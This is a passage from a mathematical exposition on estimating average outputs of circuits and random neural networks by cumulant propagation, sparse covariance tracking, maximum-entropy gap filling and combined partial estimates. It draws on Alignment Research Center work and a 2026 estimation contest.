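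Covariance propagation already does this at a squaring gate, and power cumulants extend the idea to higher orders. When a circuit computes $z^8$ by squaring three times, the general recursion estimates its mean as 25 with $K=3$ and 57 with $K=4$. Computing the powers first gives 57 with $K=3$ and the exact mean, 105, with $K=4$.

The second adjustment is the extra number that the algorithm tracks when $K$ is odd, to account for cumulants of order $K+1$ in which every neuron appears an even number of times. For $K=3$, these include $\kappa(X_i,X_i,X_j,X_j)$ for every pair of neurons. Tracking them individually would take about $n^2$ numbers, so the algorithm tracks only their sum,

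$$\sum_{i,j}\kappa(X_i,X_i,X_j,X_j),$$

which Wu and colleagues call the full trace. One number is enough because the next layer's random weights favour no direction over any other, so the sum determines the main contribution to the next layer. When $K$ is even, $K+1$ is odd, so the neurons cannot all appear an even number of times.

### The algorithm for $K=2$

For a network, covariance propagation starts with a mean vector $\mu=0$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ equal to the identity. In each layer, it does the following:

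1. Multiply by the weight matrix: $\mu\leftarrow W\mu$ and $\Sigma\leftarrow W\Sigma W^{\top}$.
2. For each neuron $i$, let $Y$ be a normal variable with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\Sigma_{ii}$, and compute
$$a_i=\mathbb{E}[\phi(Y)],\qquad b_i=\mathbb{E}[\phi(Y)^2],\qquad c_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\phi(Y)\,(Y-\mu_i)]}{\Sigma_{ii}}.$$
3. Set the neuron's mean to $a_i$ and its variance to $b_i-a_i^2$. Multiply its covariance with each other neuron $j$ by $c_ic_j$.

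No activation follows the last weight matrix, so the algorithm multiplies $\mu$ by that matrix and returns the result. The number $c_i$ is the average slope of $\phi$, written in a form that also works for functions with corners, like ReLU.

If $\phi$ squares its input and $Y$ is standard normal, then $a_i=1$, $b_i=3$ and $c_i=0$. The neuron gets a variance of 2 and a covariance of 0 with every other neuron, the same values the product-gate rules give. To test the effect of the exact variance, Wu and colleagues also ran a version that sets the variance to $c_i^2\,\Sigma_{ii}$, the first term of the series.

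They call the $K=1$ version "mean propagation", but it differs from the arithmetic circuit method of the same name because it also tracks the average variance in each layer, which is the full trace for $K=1$ divided by the width. It can therefore estimate the mean of $z^2$ as $0^2+1=1$, where the circuit method gives 0.

### Tests on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested their algorithms on random ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, 2 to 12 hidden layers and $K$ from 1 to 4. They averaged the squared error over all output neurons and five random seeds. They ran each network on $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) samples to get the true means. They divided each squared error by the variance of a single run, so that sampling with $N$ runs has an error of exactly $1/N$.

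With both adjustments, the error fell roughly in proportion to $1/n^K$ at large widths. Without them, it stayed about the same regardless of width. The tests removed both adjustments together, but comparing values of $K$ partly separates their effects. With $K=1$, power cumulants make no difference, so the extra error comes from dropping the trace. With $K=2$ or $K=4$, there is no trace to drop, so the extra error comes from the inexact treatment of repeated neurons.

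The advantage over sampling shrank with depth. At width 256, the factorized versions, which store the highest-order cumulants more compactly, beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and about 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its samples more evenly than random sampling does, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. In narrow networks, raising $K$ could make the estimates worse.

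For a network with $L$ hidden layers, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most about $(L/n)^K$, times a constant that depends on $K$. In their tests, it grew roughly as $L^K$ in deep networks, while the error of sampling does not grow with depth. The factorized versions take about $n^KL^2$ operations, and each sample takes about $n^2L$. Apart from constants, their advantage over sampling should therefore be about

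$$\frac{n^2}{L^{K+1}}.$$

With $n=256$ and $K=4$, this is about 2,000 for 2 hidden layers, 64 for 4 and 2 for 8. The omitted constants apparently turn the gain at 8 layers into a loss.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms did less well on running time, though they still beat sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers. Most of their running time went to a small share of the operations, which ran in slow Python code. The operation counts also leave out repeated work that the code did on symmetric tables. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to close most of the gap between the two measures. Tests with two other activation functions, GELU and tanh, gave similar results.

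### Rare events and training

In another test, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation with a function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that its mean is the probability of exceeding 3. For networks of width 256 with $K=3$, the estimate took about as much computation as 5,695 samples. When the probability was around two in a million, about 100 times too small to detect reliably with that many samples, the relative error was under 30%.

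Most of the improvement came from the third-order cumulants. Estimating only the pre-threshold mean and variance from samples and then assuming a Gaussian did worse. Adding a third cumulant estimated from the samples helped, but the propagated cumulants were more accurate. For probabilities near one in a hundred million, no method did much better than guessing zero.

The estimates are differentiable, so one can also use them to train a network. Wu and colleagues trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, minimising an estimate of their average squared difference,

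$$\mathbb{E}[(A-B)^2]=(\mathbb{E}[A]-\mathbb{E}[B])^2+\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

Training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggest the guarantees may stop applying once training changes the weights. Sampling errors also tend to average out over many training steps, while a biased estimate can err in the same direction each time.

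The exact variances can themselves create such a bias, because the algorithm still approximates the covariances. Suppose a student neuron exactly copies a teacher neuron with a standard normal input. With $K=2$, the algorithm correctly computes the variance of each ReLU output as 0.341, but estimates their covariance as 0.25, so it estimates their mean squared difference as 0.18 instead of 0. Covariance propagation makes the same kind of mistake when a circuit computes $z^2$ twice. The approximation is accurate for weakly correlated neurons, but a student neuron that imitates its teacher well is strongly correlated with it.

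The Alignment Research Center says that particular higher-order cumulants can become much more important in trained networks. It expects an estimator to need some form of "advice" about which ones to track, updated at each step of training.

### What the theorems guarantee

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about networks with a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and random weights. The first says that the basic algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$, the same as sampling, provided that the target $\varepsilon^2$ shrinks no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$ as the width $n$ grows. The second says that the factorized version takes only $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$ if $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$.

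The basic algorithm beats sampling by a factor of $n$ when the target is exactly $n^{-K}$. In general it only matches sampling, because $K$ must be a whole number and a slightly stricter target may require the next value of $K$, which removes the advantage.

The proof follows the errors through the layers. They start at zero because the input's cumulants are known exactly. After a polynomial activation, each new error is a finite sum of products of cumulants, each containing at least one error from before the activation. Together with bounds on the true cumulants, this keeps the mean squared error of order $n^{-K}$ in every layer. The constants can grow from layer to layer, so the proof does not show how the error depends on depth.

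Networks with polynomial activations are arithmetic circuits, with the weights as constant wires, so the theorems cover a family of arithmetic circuits. But they guarantee a small error only on average over the random weights, so an individual circuit can still have a large error. These circuits also never multiply two different neurons, because every product, apart from multiplications by constants, is part of a power of a single weighted sum.

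### A contest on deeper networks

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning contests, invited the public to find better methods for estimating the average outputs of random ReLU networks. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that ARC's own methods "break down as the depth grows". Contestants had to work within a fixed number of operations, and they could use sampling. The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with 8 layers. Phase 1 raised the depth to 32, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*.

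The best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, by the contestant skibidi toilet (2026), uses the fact that doubling the input of a ReLU network without bias terms doubles its output. The average over the input's length is then a known constant, so the method only has to estimate the average over directions, which it does by running the network on a carefully chosen set of them.

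The budget and scoring help explain why sampling did well. The budget of $2.72\times10^{11}$ operations allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network, enough for a relative squared error of about $1/65{,}000$. For covariance propagation, the conjectured formula gives a relative squared error of $(32/256)^2=1/64$ if the constant is 1. Covariance propagation would use only a small part of the budget, but under AIcrowd's scoring rule, saving computation could at most halve a contestant's score (lower is better). By Wu and colleagues' operation counts, $K=3$ would have exceeded the budget.

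For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep so that cumulant propagation would be more competitive. The new budget still allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs, but the covariance propagation formula now gives $(16/1024)^2=1/4{,}096$. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026.

### Products of two different wires in neural networks

Many networks do multiply the outputs of different neurons. In a gated unit, for example, one part of the network computes a scaling factor for another part's output. *Propagating Variational Model Uncertainty for Bioacoustic Call Label Smoothing* (2022) carries means and variances through such a unit in a network that classifies animal calls. It treats the scaled output as the product of two normal variables and uses the known formulas for that product's mean and variance.

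For networks with uncertain weights, *Analytically Tractable Bayesian Deep Q-Learning* (2021) uses the same Gaussian approximation of products as Goulet and colleagues. Errors from Gaussian approximations can build up quickly from layer to layer. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) reports that one method that tracks each layer's full covariance matrix gives significantly distorted predictions after five layers.

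Attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind language models, computes a query, a key and a value for each position in a text. It then multiplies queries by keys to get scores, turns the scores into weights and multiplies the weights by the values. The queries, keys and values all depend on the same inputs, so attention contains many shared subcircuits.

*Transformers Get Stable* (2024) reports that moments calculated by treating the attention scores as independent of the values differed strongly from simulations. In a simplified test, the formula for independent factors failed when both factors used the same input but worked when one used a fresh random input. The simplest example has a score $wx$ and a value $x$, where $x$ is standard normal and $w$ is a constant. Their product, $wx^2$, has mean $w$ and variance $2w^2$, but assuming independence would give mean 0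 and variance $w^2$.

Tracking all the covariances in a large transformer takes too much memory, so researchers who want to measure a model's uncertainty have looked for shortcuts. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) considers two. One applies the variance formula for independent factors to both multiplications. For a query entry $q$ and a key entry $k$, with the symbols also standing for their means, this gives

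$$q^2\,\mathrm{Var}(k)+k^2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(q)\,\mathrm{Var}(k).$$

With this rule, the variances could grow quickly with more layers, because each multiplication compounded the growth. Tracking full covariances might have fixed this but required too much computation. The researchers chose the other rule, which treats the attention weights as fixed numbers and tracks variance only in the values. This is faster and avoids the compounding, but it ignores any uncertainty about which parts of the text the model attends to.

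*Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the attention weights fixed, but it computes exact Gaussian means and variances at the activation functions. Earlier work on large models had used a linear approximation around the mean, which would again give a variance of 0 for a squaring function with a mean-zero input.

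The evaluation used six image and visual question-answering benchmarks. One measure was the share of cases a model could answer while keeping its error rate below 0.5%. The average share was 19.1% with exact activation moments, versus 17.4% with the straight-line approximation. The full method also rescales the variances at several layers, using factors fitted to held-out data, to correct errors that build up with depth. Replacing these factors with a single one at the output lowered the share to 16.6%, so correcting the accumulated errors mattered at least as much as computing the activation variances exactly.

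## Tracking only some covariances, and estimates that cannot be true

Covariance propagation computes a covariance for every pair of wires, even though many are close to zero or never affect the output. Christiano and colleagues describe a faster version, sparse covariance propagation, which tracks only some of the pairs. However, it can return a negative estimate for the mean of a square.

The algorithm takes a circuit and a list of pairs of wires. The list is the "argument" given to a heuristic estimator, since it specifies which wires to treat as related. The algorithm uses the update rules of covariance propagation, but treats a covariance as zero if its pair is not on the list. A variance is the covariance of a wire with itself, so the algorithm tracks it only if the list pairs the wire with itself. Given several lists, the algorithm tracks every pair that appears on any of them. It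 reduces to mean propagation when the list is empty and to covariance propagation when the list contains every pair.

The running time grows with the number of gates plus the length of the list, rather than with the square of the number of gates. For a circuit with a million wires, a list of five million pairs would reduce the work by a factor of nearly 100,000.

### Choosing the pairs

Listing only the two factors of a product is usually not enough. In the small circuit from the first section, $x_4=z_1+z_2$ and $x_5=z_2+1$ are the factors of the output, and their covariance is 1. The algorithm computes it in three steps:

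$$\mathrm{Var}(x_2)=1\;\to\;\mathrm{Cov}(x_2,x_4)=1\;\to\;\mathrm{Cov}(x_4,x_5)=1,$$

where $x_2$ is the input $z_2$. A list with these three entries, out of 21 in the full table, gives the correct output mean of 1. Without any one of the three, the estimate falls back to 0. A useful list therefore has to trace each dependence back to its source.

Christiano and colleagues also consider a circuit that computes $m$ weighted sums of $m$ inputs, then $m$ weighted sums of those. The variance of each final value is a sum of $m^3$ terms. If the algorithm tracks about $m$ covariances between the intermediate values, it can estimate all the final variances in roughly $m^2$ steps, but each estimate includes only about $m^2$ of the $m^3$ terms. The estimates can still be very accurate. For example, if each row of weights in the first layer is a small random rotation of the row before, covariances shrink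 exponentially with the distance between rows, so tracking only those between nearby rows captures almost all of the variance.

### When a true covariance makes the estimate worse

Suppose a circuit computes $AB+CD$ from four wires with mean zero, where $\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)=1$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(C,D)=-1$. The true mean of the output is 0. The estimate is also 0 if we track neither covariance, 1 if we track only $\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$, and 0 again if we track both. Adding $\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$ alone makes the estimate worse, even though its value is correct, because the errors from omitting the two covariances had cancelled each other.

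Christiano and colleagues illustrate this setback with three unknown numbers, each 1 or $-1$, whose sum has an initial estimate of 0. A proof that the first number is 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If the other two are both $-1$, the true sum is $-1$, so the proof increases the error from 1 to 2. If independent fair coin flips determine the numbers, this happens one time in four. The proof reduces the error in the other three cases, and the squared error averaged over all four falls from 3 to 2.

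That average applies only if nobody chose which number to reveal based on its value. Suppose a circuit adds 10,000 products, and the factors of each product have a covariance of 1 or $-1$, with the sign chosen at random. The true total is typically within a few hundred of zero. But someone who lists only the positive covariances can push the estimate to about 5,000, even though every covariance listed is correct.

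Christiano and colleagues considered having two opponents supply the arguments, one trying to raise the estimate and the other to lower it. This can fail if one side has more efficient arguments. In their example, the opponents argue about the value of an infinite sum that has a finite total but whose terms shrink slowly. The positive terms are rarer but larger, so each argument for a higher total moves the estimate further than the opposing argument does, and the estimate grows without limit. Even with a proof that the answer lies in a fixed range, the estimate may not converge.

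They still regard the estimates as reasonable when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, suggest penalising an argument for each computation it contains. When someone searches for arguments, the penalty would favour short explanations over long lists of convenient terms, but a cherry-picked list could still mislead the estimator.

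### Negative squares and negative probabilities

Let $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ have mean zero and variance 1, with $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)=\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)=0.9$. Multiplying out a square gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-2Y+Z)^2]=6-4(0.9)-4(0.9)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=-1.2+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z).$$

If the list omits the pair $X,Z$, the algorithm sets the last covariance to zero and returns $-1.2$. This cannot be the mean of a square, because the square of a real number is never negative. $X$ and $Z$ are both strongly correlated with $Y$, so they must also be correlated with each other, and their covariance must lie between 0.62 and 1.

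Longer chains make the problem worse. Take five variables with variance 1, where each has covariance 0.9 with the next. If the algorithm tracks only the covariances between neighbours and treats the rest as zero, its estimate for the variance of $y_1-y_2+y_3-y_4+y_5$ is $5-2\cdot4\cdot0.9=-2.2$. For $m$ variables with alternating signs, the estimate is $1.8-0.8m$, which is $-78.2$ when $m=100$.

In circuits that compute with bits, the same mistake can produce negative probabilities. Let $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ be fair bits, where $Y$ agrees with each of the other two 95% of the time. The polynomial

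$$Y-XY-YZ+XZ$$

equals 1 if $Y$ differs from both $X$ and $Z$, and 0 otherwise. The means of $XY$ and $YZ$ are both 0.475. With the covariance of $X$ and $Z$ set to zero, the mean of $XZ$ is 0.25, so the probability comes out at $0.5-0.95+0.25=-0.2$.

The full covariance table never gives a negative variance, so the failures above come from mixing correct entries with zeros. According to Christiano and colleagues, cumulant propagation has all the properties they want from a heuristic estimator except respect for proofs. For example, the algorithm has no way to use the simple proof that a square is non-negative.

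### The same failure at higher orders

Tracking every covariance avoids negative variances. At higher orders, even a complete table up to order $K$ omits the entries above $K$, and setting those to zero can again produce impossible values.

Christiano and colleagues give an example with one variable. Let $X$ have mean 0, variance 1, third and fifth cumulants 0 and fourth cumulant 100, and suppose that the algorithm sets the sixth cumulant to zero. By the partition formula,

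$$\mathbb{E}[X^4]=3+100=103,\qquad\mathbb{E}[X^6]=15+15\cdot100=1{,}515,$$

and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[(100X-X^3)^2]=10{,}000-200\cdot103+1{,}515=-9{,}085.$$

The paper prints $-8{,}485$ because it uses 100 for the mean of $X^4$ instead of 103. The conclusion is the same.

The sixth cumulant must in fact be very large. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\mathbb{E}[X^4]^2$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[X^2]\,\mathbb{E}[X^6]$. Write $\kappa_r$ for the cumulant of $r$ copies of $X$. When the variance is 1 and the odd cumulants vanish, the inequality becomes

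$$\kappa_6\ge\kappa_4^2-9\kappa_4-6.$$

*Staying positive* (2026), a physics paper on random noise, derives the same bound for any variance. For the example it gives $\kappa_6\ge9{,}094$.

With variance 1, $\kappa_6$ cannot be zero if $\kappa_4$ exceeds about 9.6. Small circuits can easily produce such values of $\kappa_4$. For example, if $z$ is a standard normal input, $z^3$ rescaled to variance 1 has a fourth cumulant of 43.2. An algorithm that computed the first five cumulants exactly and set the sixth to zero would therefore assign a negative mean to some square.

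### Marcinkiewicz's theorem

Józef Marcinkiewicz's 1939 theorem rules out this kind of truncation in general. Kakosyan and Klebanov (2024), in *On an arithmetical property of moments and cumulants*, state it in terms of cumulants: if all cumulants of a distribution are zero from some order on, the distribution is Gaussian. (A constant counts as a Gaussian with variance zero.) So no distribution has a last non-zero cumulant of order three or higher.

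By the original theorem, if the characteristic function $\mathbb{E}[e^{itX}]$ equals $e^{g(t)}$ for some polynomial $g$, then $g$ has degree at most two. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that the cumulant version needs an extra step, because cumulants are only the coefficients of a series and may not determine the function. If only finitely many cumulants are non-zero, the partition formula has no large blocks, so the moments grow slowly enough for the series to determine the function.

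The rest of the proof is short. Suppose that $\mathbb{E}[e^{sX}]=e^{P(s)}$ for all complex $s$, where $P$ is a polynomial of degree $n\ge3$ with real coefficients. Write $s=a+ib$. Since $e^{ibX}$ always has absolute value 1, the average of $e^{aX}e^{ibX}$ cannot exceed the average of $e^{aX}$ in absolute value. So

$$\operatorname{Re}P(a+ib)\le P(a)$$

for all real $a$ and $b$. When $s$ is large, the leading term $cs^n$ dominates. If $c$ is positive, let $s$ grow at an angle of $2\pi/n$ to the real axis. On the left, the leading term is $c|s|^n$. On the right, it is $c|s|^n\cos^n(2\pi/n)$, which is smaller when $n\ge3$, so the inequality fails. If $c$ is negative, an angle of $\pi/n$ gives the same contradiction. For $n=2$ and a positive $c$, both sides are equal at the first angle, which is why Gaussians escape.

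An algorithm that stops at covariances ($K=2$) can treat the wires as jointly Gaussian. By the theorem, if it keeps any non-zero cumulant of order three or more but sets all cumulants above $K$ to zero, no distribution has the resulting cumulants. For a single wire, a list of moments belongs to some distribution exactly when no squared polynomial has a negative mean, so some polynomial in that wire must have a square whose estimated mean is negative. This polynomial may have a high degree, so a particular circuit need not compute it, and the estimates for wires of low formal degree can still be exact.

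One squaring gate is enough for an example. Let $W=z^2-1$, which has mean 0, variance 2, third cumulant 8 and fourth cumulant 48. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(W^2-4W-2)^2]=\mathbb{E}[W^4]-36.$$

The true value of $\mathbb{E}[W^4]$ is $3\cdot2^2+48=60$, so the mean of the square is 24. Keeping the exact third cumulant but setting the fourth to zero gives an estimate of $12-36=-24$.

*Constructing, characterizing, and simulating Gaussian and higher-order point distributions* explains that the theorem extends to joint distributions of many variables. For random collections of points, the same paper describes different statistics, called factorial cumulants, which can all be zero beyond some finite order above two, even though nonzero ordinary cumulants continue to arbitrarily high orders. Factorial cumulants apply to counts, whereas the wires of an arithmetic circuit can take any real value.

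### Clipping at zero

The simplest repair is to replace a negative estimate with zero whenever someone supplies a proof that the quantity is a square or a sum of squares. Christiano and colleagues call this "highly unsatisfying". The repair discards the calculation that led to the estimate and returns the smallest value a sum of squares can take.

The covariance of $X$ and $Z$ is at least 0.62, so the mean of $(X-2Y+Z)^2$ is at least 0.04, and the clipped estimate of 0 is still impossible. Clipping also makes the estimates inconsistent, because the estimates for the terms of the expanded square still sum to $-1.2$ while the estimate for the square itself is 0.

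### Filling gaps by maximum entropy

A better repair is to replace the missing covariance with a more plausible value than zero. Among all distributions with the known means and covariances, one can choose the one with the largest entropy. For the three-variable example, this gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}=0.81.$$

To see why, let $c$ be the missing covariance. The entropy of a Gaussian increases with the determinant of its covariance matrix, which here equals $0.19^2-(c-0.81)^2$, so the entropy is largest at $c=0.81$, the middle of the possible range. The mean of $(X-2Y+Z)^2$ is then 0.42. Since the filled-in matrix belongs to an actual Gaussian distribution, no square of a polynomial in $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ can have a negative mean.

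With this choice, $X$ and $Z$ are independent once $Y$ is fixed. We still presume independence, but between what remains of $X$ and $Z$ after accounting for $Y$. In the example with bits, presuming independence given $Y$ changes the estimated probability from $-0.2$ to $0.05^2=0.0025$.

For a chain, the missing covariance between two wires is the product of the covariances along the path between them, divided by the variances of the wires in between. In the five-variable example, wires $k$ steps apart get a covariance of $0.9^k$, and the variance of the alternating sum becomes

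$$5-7.2+4.86-2.916+1.3122\approx1.06.$$

We can compute the variance of the sum without filling in the whole matrix. The maximum-entropy model treats each wire in the chain as 0.9 times the previous one plus independent noise with variance 0.19. Starting at the end of the chain, we replace $y_5$ with $0.9y_4$ plus noise, which changes the coefficient of $y_4$ from $-1$ to $-0.1$. We then replace $y_4$ in the same way, and continue until only $y_1$ and noise terms remain. The variance of the sum is the variance of the $y_1$ term plus the variances of the noise terms, none of which can be negative. The work grows linearly with the length of the chain.

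The same method works when the tracked pairs form a tree, in which exactly one path connects any two wires. If the pairs form a loop, some wires have two paths between them, and the product formula does not determine which to use. One can still search for the maximum-entropy distribution directly, but this is no faster than tracking every covariance. Christiano and colleagues did not know whether their linear-time method could be generalised.

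### Where maximum entropy fails

At higher orders, there may be no maximum-entropy distribution. A distribution with variance 1 and fourth cumulant 100, like the earlier variable's, can have entropy as close as we like to that of a standard normal if it is a normal distribution mixed with very rare, very large outliers. For example, if $X$ is normally distributed except for a one-in-a-million chance of being close to 100 or $-100$, the outliers add only 0.01 to the variance but 100 to the mean of $X^4$.

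As the outliers become rarer and larger, the entropy approaches that of the normal distribution without reaching it, while the sixth cumulant grows without bound. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar mixture and conclude that maximum entropy cannot be the basis of a reasonable algorithm for circuits.

In other cases a maximum-entropy distribution exists but is too hard to compute. Suppose we know the joint distribution of every five of six variables, but not the sixth-order cumulant of all six. The mean of their product under maximum entropy is then well defined, but Christiano and colleagues knew of no way to approximate it in polynomial time.

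Permanents raise a similar problem even when no moments are missing. A short proof shows that the permanent of a positive semidefinite matrix is never negative. But its terms can have either sign, so a partial sum can be negative.

For example, take six arrows of length 1 in a plane, two along each of three directions 120 degrees apart. Let $a_{ij}$ be the dot product of arrows $i$ and $j$, which is 1 if they point the same way and $-\tfrac12$ otherwise. The permanent of this matrix has 720 terms. The product of the diagonal entries contributes 1. Another 16 terms are products of three diagonal entries and three entries of $-\tfrac12$, so each contributes $-\tfrac18$. Adding only these 17 terms gives an estimate of $1-2=-1$, but the permanent is 24.75.

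Clipping the estimate to zero amounts to guessing that the other 703 terms add up to exactly 1. Christiano and colleagues have a better method when the terms on the list come from permutations that give the same result in any order. They represent each term as a correlation between two random variables and fill in the rest by maximum entropy. They did not know how to extend this to other lists.

Circuits that square a product of Gaussian variables have the same problem, because the mean is closely related to a permanent. Computing the permanent more accurately is not a practical solution. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues cite a 2024 result that for positive semidefinite matrices with $n$ rows, it is NP-hard to approximate the permanent even to within a factor of $e^{0.577n}$, which is about $10^{25}$ for $n=100$.

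### Combining partial estimates

If two arguments each account for some of the terms in a large sum, an estimator has to combine them. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied this problem for the expected product of $n$ jointly normal variables with mean zero. By Isserlis' theorem, the exact answer is a sum over all pairings of the variables, and each partial estimate adds up some of the terms. Alignment Research Center's *Research update*, which summarizes the work, says this problem captures the main difficulty of estimating the average output of an arithmetic circuit.

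A partial estimate can include many pairings and still be easy to compute. For instance, dividing 40 variables into ten blocks of four and allowing only pairings within blocks gives $3^{10}=59{,}049$ pairings, but their sum is the product of ten three-term sums, one for each block. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues allow any set of pairings built from single pairs by repeatedly combining separate blocks or taking unions of non-overlapping sets.

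They started from the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it predicts that a new argument will raise its estimate, it should raise the estimate now. They first tried to state this as a rule about the estimator's predictions of its own output. But an estimator could satisfy such a rule by treating questions about itself as a special case, and the rule gives little guidance on how to estimate anything else. So they instead used average errors over a chosen distribution of problems.

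Let $Y$ be the true answer, $f$ the estimate and $X$ some other quantity that one can compute. The estimate is "$X$-accurate" if

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-f)X]=0,$$

where the average is over the distribution of problems. This means that adding a multiple of $X$ to $f$ cannot reduce the mean squared error. With $X=1$, the condition requires the errors to average to zero. With $X=f$, which they call self-accuracy, it means that multiplying the estimate by a constant cannot improve it.

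They drew every covariance between different variables independently from a standard normal distribution, and made the variances large enough for the covariance matrix to be valid. The products for any two different pairings are then uncorrelated, so each partial sum is accurate with respect to 1 and itself. The question is whether one can efficiently combine two partial sums, $X_S$ and $X_T$, into an estimate that is accurate with respect to $X_S$, $X_T$, 1 and itself.

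Linear regression gives such an estimate. With four variables, call the products for the three pairings $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, and let $X_S=p_1+p_2$ and $X_T=p_2+p_3$. The regression estimate is

$$\tfrac23(X_S+X_T)=\tfrac23p_1+\tfrac43p_2+\tfrac23p_3.$$

Counting each product once would give the exact answer, but regression uses only the two totals, so it cannot separate out $p_2$. The coefficients depend on how many pairings the two sets share, which is easy to count here.

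Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove that this count is #P-hard in general. Their proof starts from a logical formula and builds two sets of pairings. The first has one pairing for each assignment of true or false to the variables, and the second allows the seven ways of satisfying each three-variable clause. The pairings that belong to both sets correspond to the assignments that satisfy the whole formula, so counting these pairings would count those assignments.

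The proof shows that the exact linear combination cannot be computed efficiently, assuming #P-hard problems have no efficient solution. It leaves open whether some non-linear combination could meet the same conditions. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues conjecture that none can do so in polynomial time.

They also tried a weaker condition that allows small correlations between the error and the partial sums. One can estimate the overlap between two sets of pairings by drawing random pairings from one and checking how many belong to the other, then run the regression with the estimated counts. This is efficient if the partial sums are different enough. But if two exponentially large sets differ by only one pairing, it can require exponentially many samples. Penalizing large coefficients would probably remove this problem, but they expect the combined estimate might then fail self-accuracy.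 They left open whether an efficient method could satisfy all the approximate conditions.

A second test used three simple estimates of the permanent, based on the row sums, the column sums and the sum of the whole matrix. Linear regression again gives an accurate combination for matrices with independent standard normal entries, but the combined estimate can be negative even when every entry is non-negative. For a $3\times3$ matrix with a single 1 and eight zeros, the permanent is 0 and so are the row and column estimates, but the whole-matrix estimate is positive. Regression gives that estimate a negative weight, so the combined estimate is negative.

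For non-negative matrices, a more natural estimate is the product of the row and column estimates divided by the whole-matrix estimate. This corrects the whole-matrix estimate once for the rule of one entry per row and once for the rule of one entry per column. The result is never negative, but it fails the accuracy conditions.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues concluded that accuracy is the wrong way to formalise unpredictable errors. Besides these two difficulties, it requires a distribution of problems, and they saw no principled way to choose one. They still want the estimate of a sum to equal the sum of the estimates, and they still want estimates to respect proofs. An earlier algorithm by Eric Neyman, one of the group, has both properties for Boolean circuits, but its estimates can change when it receives an argument with no useful information.

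### Later work

The Alignment Research Center spent most of 2024 on modelling the joint behaviour of a network's activations or a circuit's wires, instead of combining separate arguments, its earlier approach, according to its *Research update*. In 2025 it adopted the more specific goal of outperforming random sampling, as Eric Neyman wrote in a progress report that year.

In its 2026 work on random products, the Alignment Research Center judges an estimator by its mean squared error over a known distribution of problems. The distribution is part of the problem, so nobody has to choose it arbitrarily. The centre also notes that these random problems need no list of arguments, because they have no special structure to point out. This avoids the question of which pairs to track in a particular circuit. The centre's method did worse than sampling on permanents of random 0-1 matrices, but matching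 sampling is trivial when the entries are random choices of 1 and $-1$, because the terms are uncorrelated.
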